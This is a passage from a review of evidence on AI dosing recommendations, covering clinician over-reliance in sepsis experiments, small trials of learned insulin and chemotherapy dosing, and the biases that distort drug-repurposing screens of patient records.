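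Adding an explanation made no measurable difference. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average of the group the AI Clinician had assigned them to. That helps a doctor understand why the system put the patient in that group, but not why the dose is right for the group. It doesn't show how many past patients received the dose or whether they were healthier than the rest.

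Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible as reasons. Nagendran and colleagues describe this as a paradox for designers. A system can be valuable because it finds patterns doctors cannot see, but an explanation based on an unfamiliar pattern is unlikely to persuade them.

The AI system in the simulated unit offered four kinds of explanation at once: how much better it rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the most important measurements, and the most influential training examples. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often the 19 doctors looked at each part of the room. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 times, compared with 704). They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. This difference was not significant,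 but the study had too few doctors to rule out a real increase.

The doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice either. Perhaps the doses were so extreme that nobody needed to investigate them. More doctors might have looked at the explanations if the errors had been less obvious, so the result is weak evidence about whether explanations help with difficult cases.

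Doctors' own ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation is useful. In the simulated unit, doctors' ratings of the four explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. In the 2023 experiment, the ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the explained advice.

Supporting material can also make bad advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions and then showed them answers from a language model that cites sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

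These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have been more inclined to think the sources supported it. The finding is still relevant to unsupported recommendations, because a language model could cite a real paper about a drug to justify a dose the paper never examined.

### Following part of a recommendation

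Clinicians can accept part of a treatment plan and reject the rest. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one US hospital system to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from hospital records. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when this advice differed substantially from what doctors had usually done, and they did not label it right or wrong.

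Seven participants ignored the advice in every decision. Twelve "negotiated", accepting some parts and changing or postponing others. One, for instance, agreed that the patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids for a couple of hours first. Three either took the advice completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were of their own plan, and two followed at least part of it every time.

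Participants chose exactly what the AI recommended in about 42% of decisions, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. They chose the treatment that most senior doctors had chosen unaided in 50% of decisions with the advice, down from 63% without it. Only 6 of the 36 decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice fully matched the AI's advice. Advice may therefore lead clinicians away from usual practice without getting them to adopt the treatment that the developers evaluated. The study was too small to establish this, and the differences were not statistically significant.

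Eight participants said they expected the system to follow sepsis guidelines. One rejected an early vasopressor, saying, "We never jump straight to vasopressors". Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some evidence supports giving vasopressors early, so this reaction could block good recommendations as well as bad ones. Other objections were more specific. One clinician found the recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours absurdly small, an amount that resulted from how the system divides doses into ranges.

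Eleven participants wanted more bedside information, for example from an ultrasound scan or from raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help. Gathering it seems a sensible way to settle a disagreement with a system that lacks it, but experiments that use written cases cannot show how often this would work.

Participants discussed what would persuade them to trust the system, and most often suggested a randomised trial of whether its advice improved care. Others would have accepted an association between following the advice and better outcomes, although such an association can appear even when the advice is useless. Some would consider the reputation of the developers and the journal. One suggested testing how often the system agreed with his or her own decisions, but a system that had discovered a better dose would do badly on that test.

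The doctors in the 2023 dosing experiment also rated randomised trials as only slightly more important than observational studies, with averages of 3.33 and 3.01 on a five-point scale.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on whether partial acceptance improves decisions. The researchers gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six difficult cases each. The AI system found the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, calculated the death rate after each treatment, and recommended the treatment with the lowest rate. Five experts who had not seen its advice rated every possible treatment, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

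The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three forms of advice and withheld it for one case each.

| Advice shown | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice produced significantly better or worse decisions than having none. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. When the advice was poor, they often picked a treatment one step away, such as the same amount of fluid with a different level of vasopressor support. The advice may have made them think harder about the patient, which could explain the result, but only seven participants wrote that it had.

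Physicians still over-relied on the advice. Those who saw a single recommendation chose that exact treatment in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% for unaided physicians. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Physicians who saw options to avoid were less likely to choose those options, even when the experts considered them good.

The benefit of adjusting poor advice may also depend on which cases were chosen. In the cases with poor advice, treatments one step away from the recommendation were much more likely to be optimal than those further away, but with only six cases this could be chance. If the best treatments had been far from the recommendation, moving part of the way towards it would not have helped.

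### Experience and attitude to AI

In the 2023 dosing experiment, doctors' experience and scepticism were only weakly related to how far their doses were from the AI's. All the correlations were smaller than 0.09, so each accounted for less than 1% of the variation. More experienced doctors were slightly closer to the AI's vasopressor dose (p = 0.047), but the researchers ran several tests without correcting for this, so the link may be due to chance. The experiment did not score the advice as good or bad, so it cannot show whether experience helps doctors tell good advice from bad.

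*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on mammograms in which experience gave radiologists partial protection against wrong advice. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The review treats the drops in accuracy as automation bias, a tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it.

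The radiologists were much more likely to follow wrong advice than the doctors in the simulated intensive care unit, probably in part because a wrong mammogram category can look plausible, whereas a huge overdose of vasopressor usually does not. Doctors would probably miss more unsafe doses if those doses were closer to normal.

Using a system for longer may not correct the problem. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to an effective drug. Most physicians, whatever their attitude to AI, gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them. A likely reason is that the extra doses led to more recoveries, which seemed to confirm the classification. Something similar could happen on a ward if doctors treated patients more intensively on a system's advice and credited the advice when those patients improved.

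### A wrong dose and an unfamiliar one

In the simulated intensive care unit, only the unsafe doses were extreme. A doctor who rejected every dose far from their usual practice could have scored perfectly without judging any recommendation on its merits. The same doctor would also reject every correct but unfamiliar dose, including any real discovery. The 83% figure therefore measures how well doctors detect errors that experts already recognise.

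Festor and colleagues acknowledge that sepsis treatment has no established right answer and that an unusually high or low dose could be best for some patients. They call the resulting difficulty a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system may give better advice than doctors on average but still be wrong for a particular patient, without giving the user any way to tell when it is wrong.

Expert ratings have the same limitation in the 2026 experiment. If the system had found a treatment better than any the five experts favoured, choosing it would have counted as a mistake. The experts were probably right more often than the system in these cases. When the researchers evaluated the system's advice on past records, it appeared better than doctors' decisions overall but scored below them in three of the four groups of complex patients (none of these three differences was statistically significant).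 In general, however, expert opinion cannot settle whether an unsupported dose is appropriate, because experts may never have considered it.

A better test would use cases where only the researchers know the right answer. They could invent a drug and decide how it works, or take an unfamiliar dose that a trial has found beneficial and show it to doctors who have not heard the result. They could then count how often doctors accept good unfamiliar doses and reject bad ones. None of the sepsis experiments did this, so they do not show how often clinicians would accept a correct dose that the literature does not yet support.

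Doctors also disagree about what a normal dose is. In the simulated unit, doctors with the same information chose fluid rates that differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 mL per hour, more than twice the 90 mL difference associated with AI advice in the 2023 experiment. Some of the variation may come from the task, since intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let a nurse adjust the dose. But the 2026 experiment offered broader choices, and unaided physicians still picked an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case. The experts rated one to four treatments per case as optimal.

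A dose that surprises one doctor may be what a colleague would have prescribed. This makes over-reliance hard to identify. If a doctor switches from one defensible dose to another after seeing the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the advice helped or harmed the patient without knowing which dose was better.

Some developers hope that AI advice will at least make treatment more consistent. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians chose radiotherapy doses before and after seeing recommendations from a reinforcement learning system. The clinicians changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer, and agreement among them increased. They also tended to be more confident when they chose doses close to the standard one, but this link was weak for lung cancer.

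In the 2023 sepsis experiment, doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than their usual choice and more varied when it was higher. Greater agreement is not necessarily an improvement, because doctors who follow the same recommendation could all be moving towards a worse dose.

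## Trials of learned dosing in patients

A trial can show what happens to patients when clinicians act on a system's doses. Its relevance to unsupported recommendations depends on how far the system could depart from accepted doses. In most trials so far, the system could only adjust doses within the usual range, so a good result shows that it can handle routine dosing.

### Adjusting insulin in hospital

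Doctors who treat type 2 diabetes in hospital measure blood glucose several times a day and adjust the insulin dose to match. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, describe a system called RL-DITR that makes these adjustments. It learned from the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai. One part predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose, and the other tries out doses on those predictions to learn which work best. On patients held out of training, the predictions were wrong by 2.1 mmol/L on average, which is large relative to the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

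The training limited how unusual the doses could become. In simplified form, the system minimised

L = L_outcome + ε L_doctor,

where L_outcome falls as predicted glucose control improves, L_doctor grows as the dose moves away from what the doctor gave, and ε sets how much that distance matters. Any glucose value below 3.9 also received the worst possible score. The system could in principle choose anything from 1 to 40 units, but on held-out records its doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.1 units.

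The team then compared the system with 15 doctors on 40 past patients, using doses agreed by three specialists as the reference. The system's doses differed from the reference by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. Like the expert ratings in the sepsis experiments, this test cannot show whether a dose is better than the one the experts chose.

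In the trial, 16 inpatients received the system's doses for up to five days. Doctors reviewed the regimen twice a day and could reject it. They adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean finger-prick glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

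None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia (blood sugar low enough to need treatment by staff). This is encouraging, but a trial this small cannot rule out a true risk of up to about 17%.

The trial had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the system. The patients entered hospital with poorly controlled diabetes, ate standard meals and had their insulin adjusted for several days. Most would probably have improved under any competent doctor, or even a written dosing rule. A rule that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline in earlier tests adds 6 units of insulin when glucose before breakfast is 10 mmol/L or higher. The average reading before meals on the first day was 10.2 mmol/L, so that rule would also have raised many patients' doses.

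Randomised trials have compared automated dose adjustment with adjustment by doctors. In 2020, Nimri and colleagues reported a six-month trial in 108 young people with type 1 diabetes, in which either an automated system or specialist doctors adjusted the settings of their insulin pumps. Glucose was in the target range 50.2% of the time with the system and 51.6% with the doctors. It was below 3.0 mmol/L 1.3% of the time with the system and 1.0% with the doctors. A 2025 trial by several of the RL-DITR researchers compared the two methods in about 150 inpatients with type 2 diabetes and also found similar time in range. Such results would be useful to a hospital short of diabetes specialists. But a system that gives similar doses to doctors should produce similar outcomes, so the results provide little evidence about doses that doctors would not have considered.

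### Predicting the dose a patient will need

Learned dosing could also help with drugs that have a narrow therapeutic index, meaning the dose that works is close to the dose that harms. Too little warfarin leaves a patient at risk of blood clots, and too much causes bleeding. Too little tacrolimus can let a transplant patient's body reject the new organ, and too much can damage the kidneys.

*Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?* (Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies from a literature search up to December 2025, eight of them on warfarin and five on tacrolimus. Twelve were retrospective, and none was a randomised trial, although randomised trials were eligible. The reviewers also looked for effects on bleeding, organ rejection and seizures, but found little evidence. Every result in their main comparison measures how accurately a model predicted a dose,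 a blood level or a similar quantity.

Reported accuracy varies widely between studies. A common measure is the share of predictions within 20% of the dose the patient needs, so a prediction of 4 mg for someone who needs 5 mg just qualifies. A study of 413 Chinese patients on warfarin reported 94%. The largest study, with 10,362 patients, reported 34%, and its model did no better than ordinary linear regression. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but the gap is a reason to doubt that a hospital would match the best published figure with its own patients.

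Most of the warfarin models predict the maintenance dose that a patient eventually reached. They could help doctors reach that dose sooner, but they cannot show that a different one would have been better. A surprising recommendation is also easier to check with warfarin than in sepsis. The INR, a blood test of how slowly blood clots, shows within days whether a warfarin dose is too high or too low, and doctors already know which INR to aim for.

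Medical AI for uses other than dosing these drugs also often lacks data on patient outcomes. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) cites evaluations in which prospective trials supported fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Fitting a curve to one patient

CURATE.AI, a platform from the National University of Singapore, avoids other patients' records altogether. Doctors give one patient several different doses over time and measure a marker of the response after each. The platform then fits a curve to these measurements, typically a parabola,

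y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²,

where x is the dose and y is the change in the marker. If a lower marker is better and the curve is U-shaped, the best dose is at the bottom, x = −b₁/(2b₂).

In an invented example, a tumour marker falls by 10% on 60% of the standard dose, by 18% on 80% of it, and by 18% on the full dose. The parabola through these points is y = 62 − 1.8x + 0.01x², where x is the percentage of the standard dose and y is the percentage change in the marker. Its lowest point is at x = 90, so the platform would suggest 90% of the standard dose. If the last measurement had been a fall of 14%, the suggested dose would be 83%, and if it had been a fall of 22%, the suggested dose would be 110%, which is higher than any the patient has tried. Three points determine a parabola exactly, so the fit cannot show that one of them was wrong. More measurements help, but each takes time that a patient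 with advanced cancer may not have.

Using one patient's own responses removes the differences between patients that distort hospital records, but not the effects of changes over time. If a tumour becomes resistant while doctors are lowering the dose, the curve will make the lower dose look less effective than it is. If doctors lower the dose because of a side effect just as an earlier treatment starts to work, the improvement will be wrongly attributed to the lower dose. Raising and lowering the dose in an unpredictable order would make such mistakes less likely.

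EMJ's *AI Digital Twins Personalise Chemo Dosing, Reducing Drug Use by 20%* reports a feasibility trial in 10 patients with advanced solid tumours. The platform used two blood proteins, CEA and CA125, to recommend doses of the chemotherapy drug capecitabine. Clinicians accepted 35 of 36 recommendations, and doses were about 20% lower on average. According to EMJ, the drug remained as effective. However, 10 patients are far too few to establish that, and a tumour marker can stay low without the patient living longer.

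This is the clearest case in these trials of a system advising less than the standard dose, though the doses were not unusual. Oncologists routinely cut capecitabine to about three-quarters of the starting dose when side effects are bad. The platform had a new reason for the cut, the patient's marker levels, so it did not have to wait for harm. The high rate of acceptance also suggests that the doctors considered almost none of its recommendations unreasonable.

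In a 2018 case report, Pantuck and colleagues used CURATE.AI to lower the dose of an experimental drug well below its starting level in one man with metastatic prostate cancer. This was a larger change, but the drug had no established dose for comparison.

The transplant evidence is equally small. In 2016, Zarrinpar and colleagues tried a related method in eight liver transplant recipients, four of whom received tacrolimus doses chosen from curves fitted to their own data. The doses were meant to keep the drug's blood level within a range that the transplant team had set. The method could therefore propose an unusual dose, but only to reach an accepted target, and a blood test would soon show whether it had. Doctors have no comparable test for whether a sepsis patient's vasopressor dose was right.

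More evidence may soon be available. In Clinical Research News' *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions* (2025), the platform's co-developer Dean Ho says his team has completed an immunotherapy trial and is analysing the data.

### The AI Clinician with live patients

The AI Clinician has more freedom to depart from doctors' doses than any of these systems. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* (NCT05287477, also called XP1) was to run it on current patients' records in two NHS trusts. In the first stage, the treating doctors would not see its output. In the second, the researchers would show clinicians the recommendations to find out whether they considered them acceptable.

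The evaluators had to be senior intensive care doctors. Each was to write down the fluid and vasopressor doses they would give, look at the system's doses, and say whether they had changed their mind. They would also rate the system's doses on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The study excluded patients whom doctors expected to die within 24 hours and those who were not to receive full treatment, which should keep comfort care from being mistaken for undertreatment. The researchers also planned to record how often the necessary data were missing and how long the system took to respond. These problems are easy to overlook in old records, where every laboratory result has already arrived.

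The target was only 15 participants, which is enough to find technical faults and glaring errors but far too few to measure survival. According to the registration, the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by an estimated 10% in relative terms. This estimate is much more believable than the benefit implied by the original evaluation, but a benefit that small is much harder to confirm. If 20% of patients died under usual care, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%.

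The registry entries for XP1 contain no results. One copy lists the study as recruiting and another as status unknown. According to the entry for a follow-on study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the XP1 investigators presented batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians and were able to check the algorithm's safety, but the entry gives no figures. XP2 was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. It was planned for February to June 2023, but its entry dates from the planned first day and its status is now unknown.

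An interview study offers a glimpse of what the system recommends for a real patient. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, showed a small group of London intensive care staff the case of a 45-year-old woman with sepsis. Here are the treatment she received and the treatment the AI Clinician advised, with vasopressor doses presumably in micrograms per kilogram per minute and fluids in millilitres per hour:

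| Hours from start of treatment | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure | 101 | 71 | 99 | 96 |
| Vasopressor given | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vasopressor advised | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Fluid given | 0 | 32 | 136 | 137 |
| Fluid advised | 5 | 190 | 252 | 273 |

On average the system recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors give, but from the fourth hour it did the opposite for this patient. By the seventh hour her blood pressure was well above the usual target of 65, so a lower vasopressor dose seems reasonable. But at the fourth hour her pressure was only 71, and if the drug was keeping it there, cutting the dose from 0.20 to 0.01 could have been dangerous.

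One nurse worried that so much fluid would overload a patient who was passing little urine. Another did not understand why the system kept recommending a small amount of vasopressor after blood pressure had reached its target. Running the system silently on more patients would show how common such disagreements are, but not which dose is better, because every patient would still receive the dose the doctor chose.

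### What the vasopressin trials tested

No trial has tested the learned rule for vasopressin, but the two best-known trials of the drug tested treatment close to what the rule recommends. VASST, published in 2008, enrolled patients who were already receiving at least 5 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute and added either vasopressin or more norepinephrine. VANISH, published in 2016, compared vasopressin with norepinephrine in the first hours of septic shock. It also assigned patients to a steroid or a placebo.

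| | VASST | VANISH |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 778 | 409 |
| Start of the trial drug | About 12 hours after patients qualified, on average | Within 6 hours of the onset of shock |
| Highest vasopressin dose (units per minute) | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Died within 28 days, vasopressin | 35.4% | 30.9% |
| Died within 28 days, norepinephrine | 39.3% | 27.5% |

Neither difference in deaths was statistically significant. In VASST, the confidence interval ran from a death rate 10.7 percentage points lower with vasopressin to one 2.9 points higher, so a large benefit and a small harm both remain possible.

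In VASST, vasopressin seemed to benefit only patients with less severe shock, which the investigators defined as a norepinephrine dose below 15 micrograms per minute. For an 80-kilogram patient, that is about 0.19 micrograms per kilogram per minute, close to the median of 0.20 at which the learned rule would start vasopressin. This similarity offers only limited support for the rule, because these patients were early only in the sense that their dose was low. Many had been in shock for half a day or more.

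VANISH also started vasopressin early in time, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, and found no sign that this reduced deaths. On its main outcome, 57.0% of patients given vasopressin survived without kidney failure, compared with 59.2% of those given norepinephrine. Fewer patients in the vasopressin group needed dialysis or similar support (25.4% versus 35.3%), which fits the lower odds of kidney support that OVISS found when treatment matched the rule. An effect on the kidneys is therefore better supported than an effect on survival, although the dialysis finding was a secondary result in VANISH and its confidence interval only just excluded no difference.

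Both trials compared giving vasopressin with giving norepinephrine instead. The learned rule raises a different question, whether to start vasopressin now or wait to see if the patient needs it. Suppose 1,000 patients are on a low dose of norepinephrine and 300 of them will go on to need much more. Suppose also that vasopressin saves 30 of those 300, whether it starts early or only once the dose has climbed, and does nothing for the other 700. A trial that gave it to everyone in one group and nobody in the other would find a death rate three percentage points lower with vasopressin. Yet starting early would save no more people than waiting, and it would expose the 700 patients it doesn't help to a drug that can cut off blood flow to the fingers or the bowel.

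Conversely, a drug that helps only when started early could look useless in a trial that enrolled many patients late. The results of VASST and VANISH are consistent with either possibility. Pooling them with other trials, as the sepsis guideline does, gives a more precise answer about whether vasopressin helps, but not about when to start it.

The VASSPR trial tests timing directly by comparing a low threshold for adding vasopressin with a high one. If the lower threshold saves lives, the learned rule's early starts will be much better supported. But the rule has no fixed threshold, and its start time varies from patient to patient. To find out whether this individual timing adds any benefit, investigators would have to randomise patients between the learned rule and a simple threshold, with both groups receiving the drug early.

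## Finding unexpected drug effects in patient records

Doctors already treated septic shock with vasopressin before AI systems were trained to recommend when to start it. Screening patient records, by contrast, can link a disease to a drug that nobody had proposed for it.

*High-throughput target trial emulation for Alzheimer's disease drug repurposing with real-world data* (Zang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) screened for drugs that might protect people with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems less severe than dementia) from Alzheimer's disease. The study used the health records of about 15 million patients, mostly in Florida, and MarketScan, a national database of insurance claims that covers 164 million people.

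### Imitating a trial for each drug

The study used target trial emulation, which means analysing records so that they imitate, step by step, a randomised trial one would have liked to run. The analysts first write the protocol of that trial and then look for the nearest equivalent in the records. For each drug, the protocol was roughly as follows:

| | Ideal trial | Imitation in the records |
|---|---|---|
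| Patients | Aged 50 or over, with mild cognitive impairment and no dementia | The same, identified by diagnosis codes, with at least a year of earlier records |
| Treatment | Start the drug | First prescription, with another at least a month later |
| Comparison | Start a different drug | The same |
| Assignment | Chance | The doctor's decision, with adjustment for 267 recorded characteristics |
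| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Day of the first prescription |
| Outcome | Alzheimer's disease within five years | First diagnosis code for Alzheimer's within five years |

Random assignment is the hardest part of a trial to imitate, because doctors don't prescribe at random. Analysts therefore estimate each patient's propensity score e, the probability that someone with the same recorded characteristics would get the drug instead of the comparison drug. They weight patients who took the drug by 1/e and patients who took the comparison drug by 1/(1 − e). As in off-policy evaluation, patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them count for more.

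In an invented example, 1,000 robust patients have a 10% risk of Alzheimer's and 1,000 frail patients have a 30% risk. A drug that has no effect on the disease goes to 80% of the robust patients and 20% of the frail ones. In the unweighted records, 14% of the people on the drug develop Alzheimer's, compared with 26% of the others. Weighting corrects for the imbalance by counting each robust person on the drug as 1.25 people and each frail one as 5, so that the group represents 1,000 robust and 1,000 frail patients. When the comparison group is weighted to the same mix, the risk in both groups is 20%.

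The weights can correct this difference only if the records reveal who is frail. To check the recorded characteristics, analysts calculate a standardised difference for each one,

d = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2),

where m₁ and m₀ are the weighted averages in the two groups and s₁² and s₀² are the variances. If 30% of one group and 25% of the other have diabetes, d is 0.11, just above the usual limit of 0.1. Zang and colleagues accepted a comparison if no more than 2% of the characteristics exceeded the limit, which allows five out of 267. This rule treats every characteristic as equally important, so a comparison could pass even if one of the five were age, the strongest risk factor for Alzheimer's.

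The system then estimates a hazard ratio, the rate of new Alzheimer's diagnoses among people on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group, and moves on to the next drug. Zang and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times for each drug, half the time against a randomly chosen drug and half the time against one from the same class. The Florida records included 66 drugs that had each been taken by at least 500 eligible patients, and the insurance claims included 246. Five drugs passed every test in both databases.

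| Drug | Usual purpose | Hazard ratio, Florida | Hazard ratio, insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabapentin | Seizures and pain | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Atorvastatin | High cholesterol | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Pantoprazole | Acid reflux | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Omeprazole | Acid reflux | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Fluticasone | Asthma and nasal symptoms | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The published confidence intervals are narrow, for example 0.80 to 0.83 for pantoprazole in Florida. Each is calculated for the average of up to 100 comparisons that largely reuse the same treated patients. More comparisons would narrow the interval further without adding anyone who took the drug, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

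### How a useless drug can look protective

Suppose that a database contains this invented patient, and that atorvastatin has no effect on Alzheimer's disease.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | A doctor diagnoses mild cognitive impairment |
| June 2016 | He starts atorvastatin after a routine check-up |
| March 2018 | He begins to get lost on familiar streets |
| January 2019 | A doctor diagnoses Alzheimer's disease |

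Suppose a patient first takes atorvastatin 17 months after January 2015. If analysts count him as a user from January 2015, they credit the drug with 17 healthy months before he took it. Epidemiologists call this period immortal time. If he had developed Alzheimer's in those months, he would probably never have entered the atorvastatin group, so nobody in that group can have developed Alzheimer's before starting the drug.

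Immortal time can create a large false benefit. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cancer patients die in the first year after diagnosis. At the start of the second year, half of the 800 survivors begin a useless drug, and 20% of each half die during that year. Counting from diagnosis, 80 of the 400 patients who ever took the drug die (20%), compared with 280 of the 600 who never did (47%). If follow-up starts at the first prescription, and at the same point for the other survivors, the risk is 20% in both groups. The cancer screen by Wu and colleagues is vulnerable to this bias because it started follow-up at diagnosis. A 2026 review, *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, recommends aligning eligibility, treatment assignment and the start of follow-up, as the Alzheimer's protocol largely does.

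The patient in the timeline also went to a routine check-up and agreed to take a daily pill to prevent a future illness. People who do this are more likely to exercise, eat well and follow other medical advice, and any of these habits could make the pill look effective, a problem called healthy-user bias. In a well-known example, Jackson and colleagues reported in 2006 that older Americans vaccinated against flu were less than half as likely to die as unvaccinated ones even before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have protected them.

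Wu and colleagues acknowledge that records rarely include healthy behaviour, so weighting cannot balance it. Omeprazole and atorvastatin look beneficial in both the cancer screen and the Alzheimer's screen. The drugs could help in both diseases, but people who take long-term medicines and see a doctor regularly may also do better in general.

Early symptoms can change what a doctor prescribes. Suppose a woman with the same history has her check-up on the same day in June 2016. Her doctor notices that she keeps repeating a question, investigates before adding a long-term drug, and diagnoses Alzheimer's in September. The records then show that she developed Alzheimer's without taking atorvastatin, although the disease was the reason she didn't get the drug. Analysts can reduce this bias by ignoring diagnoses made in the first year or so of follow-up, but Alzheimer's develops so slowly that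 a year may not be enough.

The same mechanism can make a drug look harmful. Low mood is sometimes an early sign of dementia, and a doctor may treat it with an antidepressant such as escitalopram. In the insurance claims, people on escitalopram had 1.56 times the rate of Alzheimer's diagnoses over two years. In the Florida records, people on the drug had 0.70 times the rate, so early symptoms cannot fully explain the results.

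Comparing users with untreated people makes several of these problems worse. An untreated person has no obvious date for follow-up to begin. They may not have seen a doctor recently, or they may be so ill that their doctor sees no point in preventive medicine. People who start a different drug for the same problem are a better comparison, because they also saw a doctor and had a similar reason for treatment.

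In the Florida data, fluticasone's hazard ratio was 0.84 against randomly chosen drugs but 1.02 against drugs in the same class, so the apparent benefit there probably came from differences between the patients. In the insurance claims, the association remained with both comparisons.

### When an effective drug looks harmful

*When deep learning meets causal inference* (Liu, Wei and Zhang, 2020), an Ohio State University preprint that led to a 2021 journal article, describes a more sophisticated method of adjustment. A neural network reads a patient's diagnoses and prescriptions in order and estimates propensity scores from them. Liu, Wei and Zhang applied the method to insurance claims for 1.2 million people with coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The outcome was a diagnosis of heart failure or stroke within two years.

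Of the 55 drugs with enough users, 16 had a statistically significant association with the outcome, and nine of these appeared to help. Liu and colleagues present six of the nine as candidates for a new use because the drug databases they checked listed no coronary indication for them. But the six include metoprolol, which doctors already give for chest pain, and two statins, pravastatin and simvastatin, even though another statin, rosuvastatin, counted as an established treatment. This suggests that the method can recover some effects doctors already know about, which is useful, but these three drugs are not new proposals.

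The seven drugs that appeared harmful show more about the bias. The table gives the difference in risk, in percentage points, between people taking each drug and people taking other drugs.

| Drug | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol | −2.3 | −4.3 |
| Carvedilol | +19.8 | +12.4 |
| Furosemide | +30.1 | +17.9 |
| Spironolactone | +39.3 | +19.0 |

Metoprolol appears to prevent heart failure and stroke, while carvedilol appears to cause them, even though both are beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Randomised trials have shown that carvedilol and spironolactone prolong life in many people with heart failure, so they are unlikely to cause it on this scale. Doctors often prescribe these two drugs to patients whose hearts are already weak, and may do so before the diagnosis appears in the insurance claims.

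The weighting passed its balance check for spironolactone, reducing the number of unbalanced characteristics from about 71 to 13 out of 1,034, yet about half of the implausible harm remained. A recommendation system that relied on these estimates could advise patients against drugs that would help them. The bias can also make a drug look protective, as it would if doctors avoided giving the drug to patients with weak hearts.

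The comparison group is part of the problem. Liu and colleagues compared each drug with randomly selected alternatives and argued that this limits confounding by indication. But a randomly selected drug usually treats a different condition, so most people in the comparison group had no particular reason to need spironolactone.

Zang and colleagues tested the same type of neural network on their Alzheimer's data and found that ordinary logistic regression balanced the groups better. They also criticise Liu and colleagues for selecting patients partly on what they were prescribed after treatment began. Zang and colleagues did this too by requiring a second prescription, though probably with less effect, since the requirement applied equally to both groups and covered a short period.

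A direct way to test an adjustment method is to try it on drugs whose effects are known. *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used British primary care records to emulate trials of beta-blockers and digoxin, applying four adjustment methods that included both statistical and deep-learning approaches. Beta-blockers reduce deaths in the type of heart failure studied, and digoxin did not change mortality in a large randomised trial. If digoxin appears to increase deaths in an emulated trial, the method has probably not fully adjusted for how sick the patients taking it were.

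### How many signals are real?

Even an unbiased screen produces many false signals, because few drugs have an undiscovered benefit for any particular disease. Suppose a system tests 1,000 drugs, of which 10 help. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit (its power) and a 5% chance of flagging a useless drug. The screen finds 8 of the 10 helpful drugs but also flags about 50 of the 990 useless ones. Only 8 of the 58 signals, about 14%, are real.

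If the analysts test these 58 drugs again in an independent database, about 6.4 of the helpful drugs and 2.5 of the useless ones pass. Replication therefore raises the share of real effects among the candidates to about 72%.

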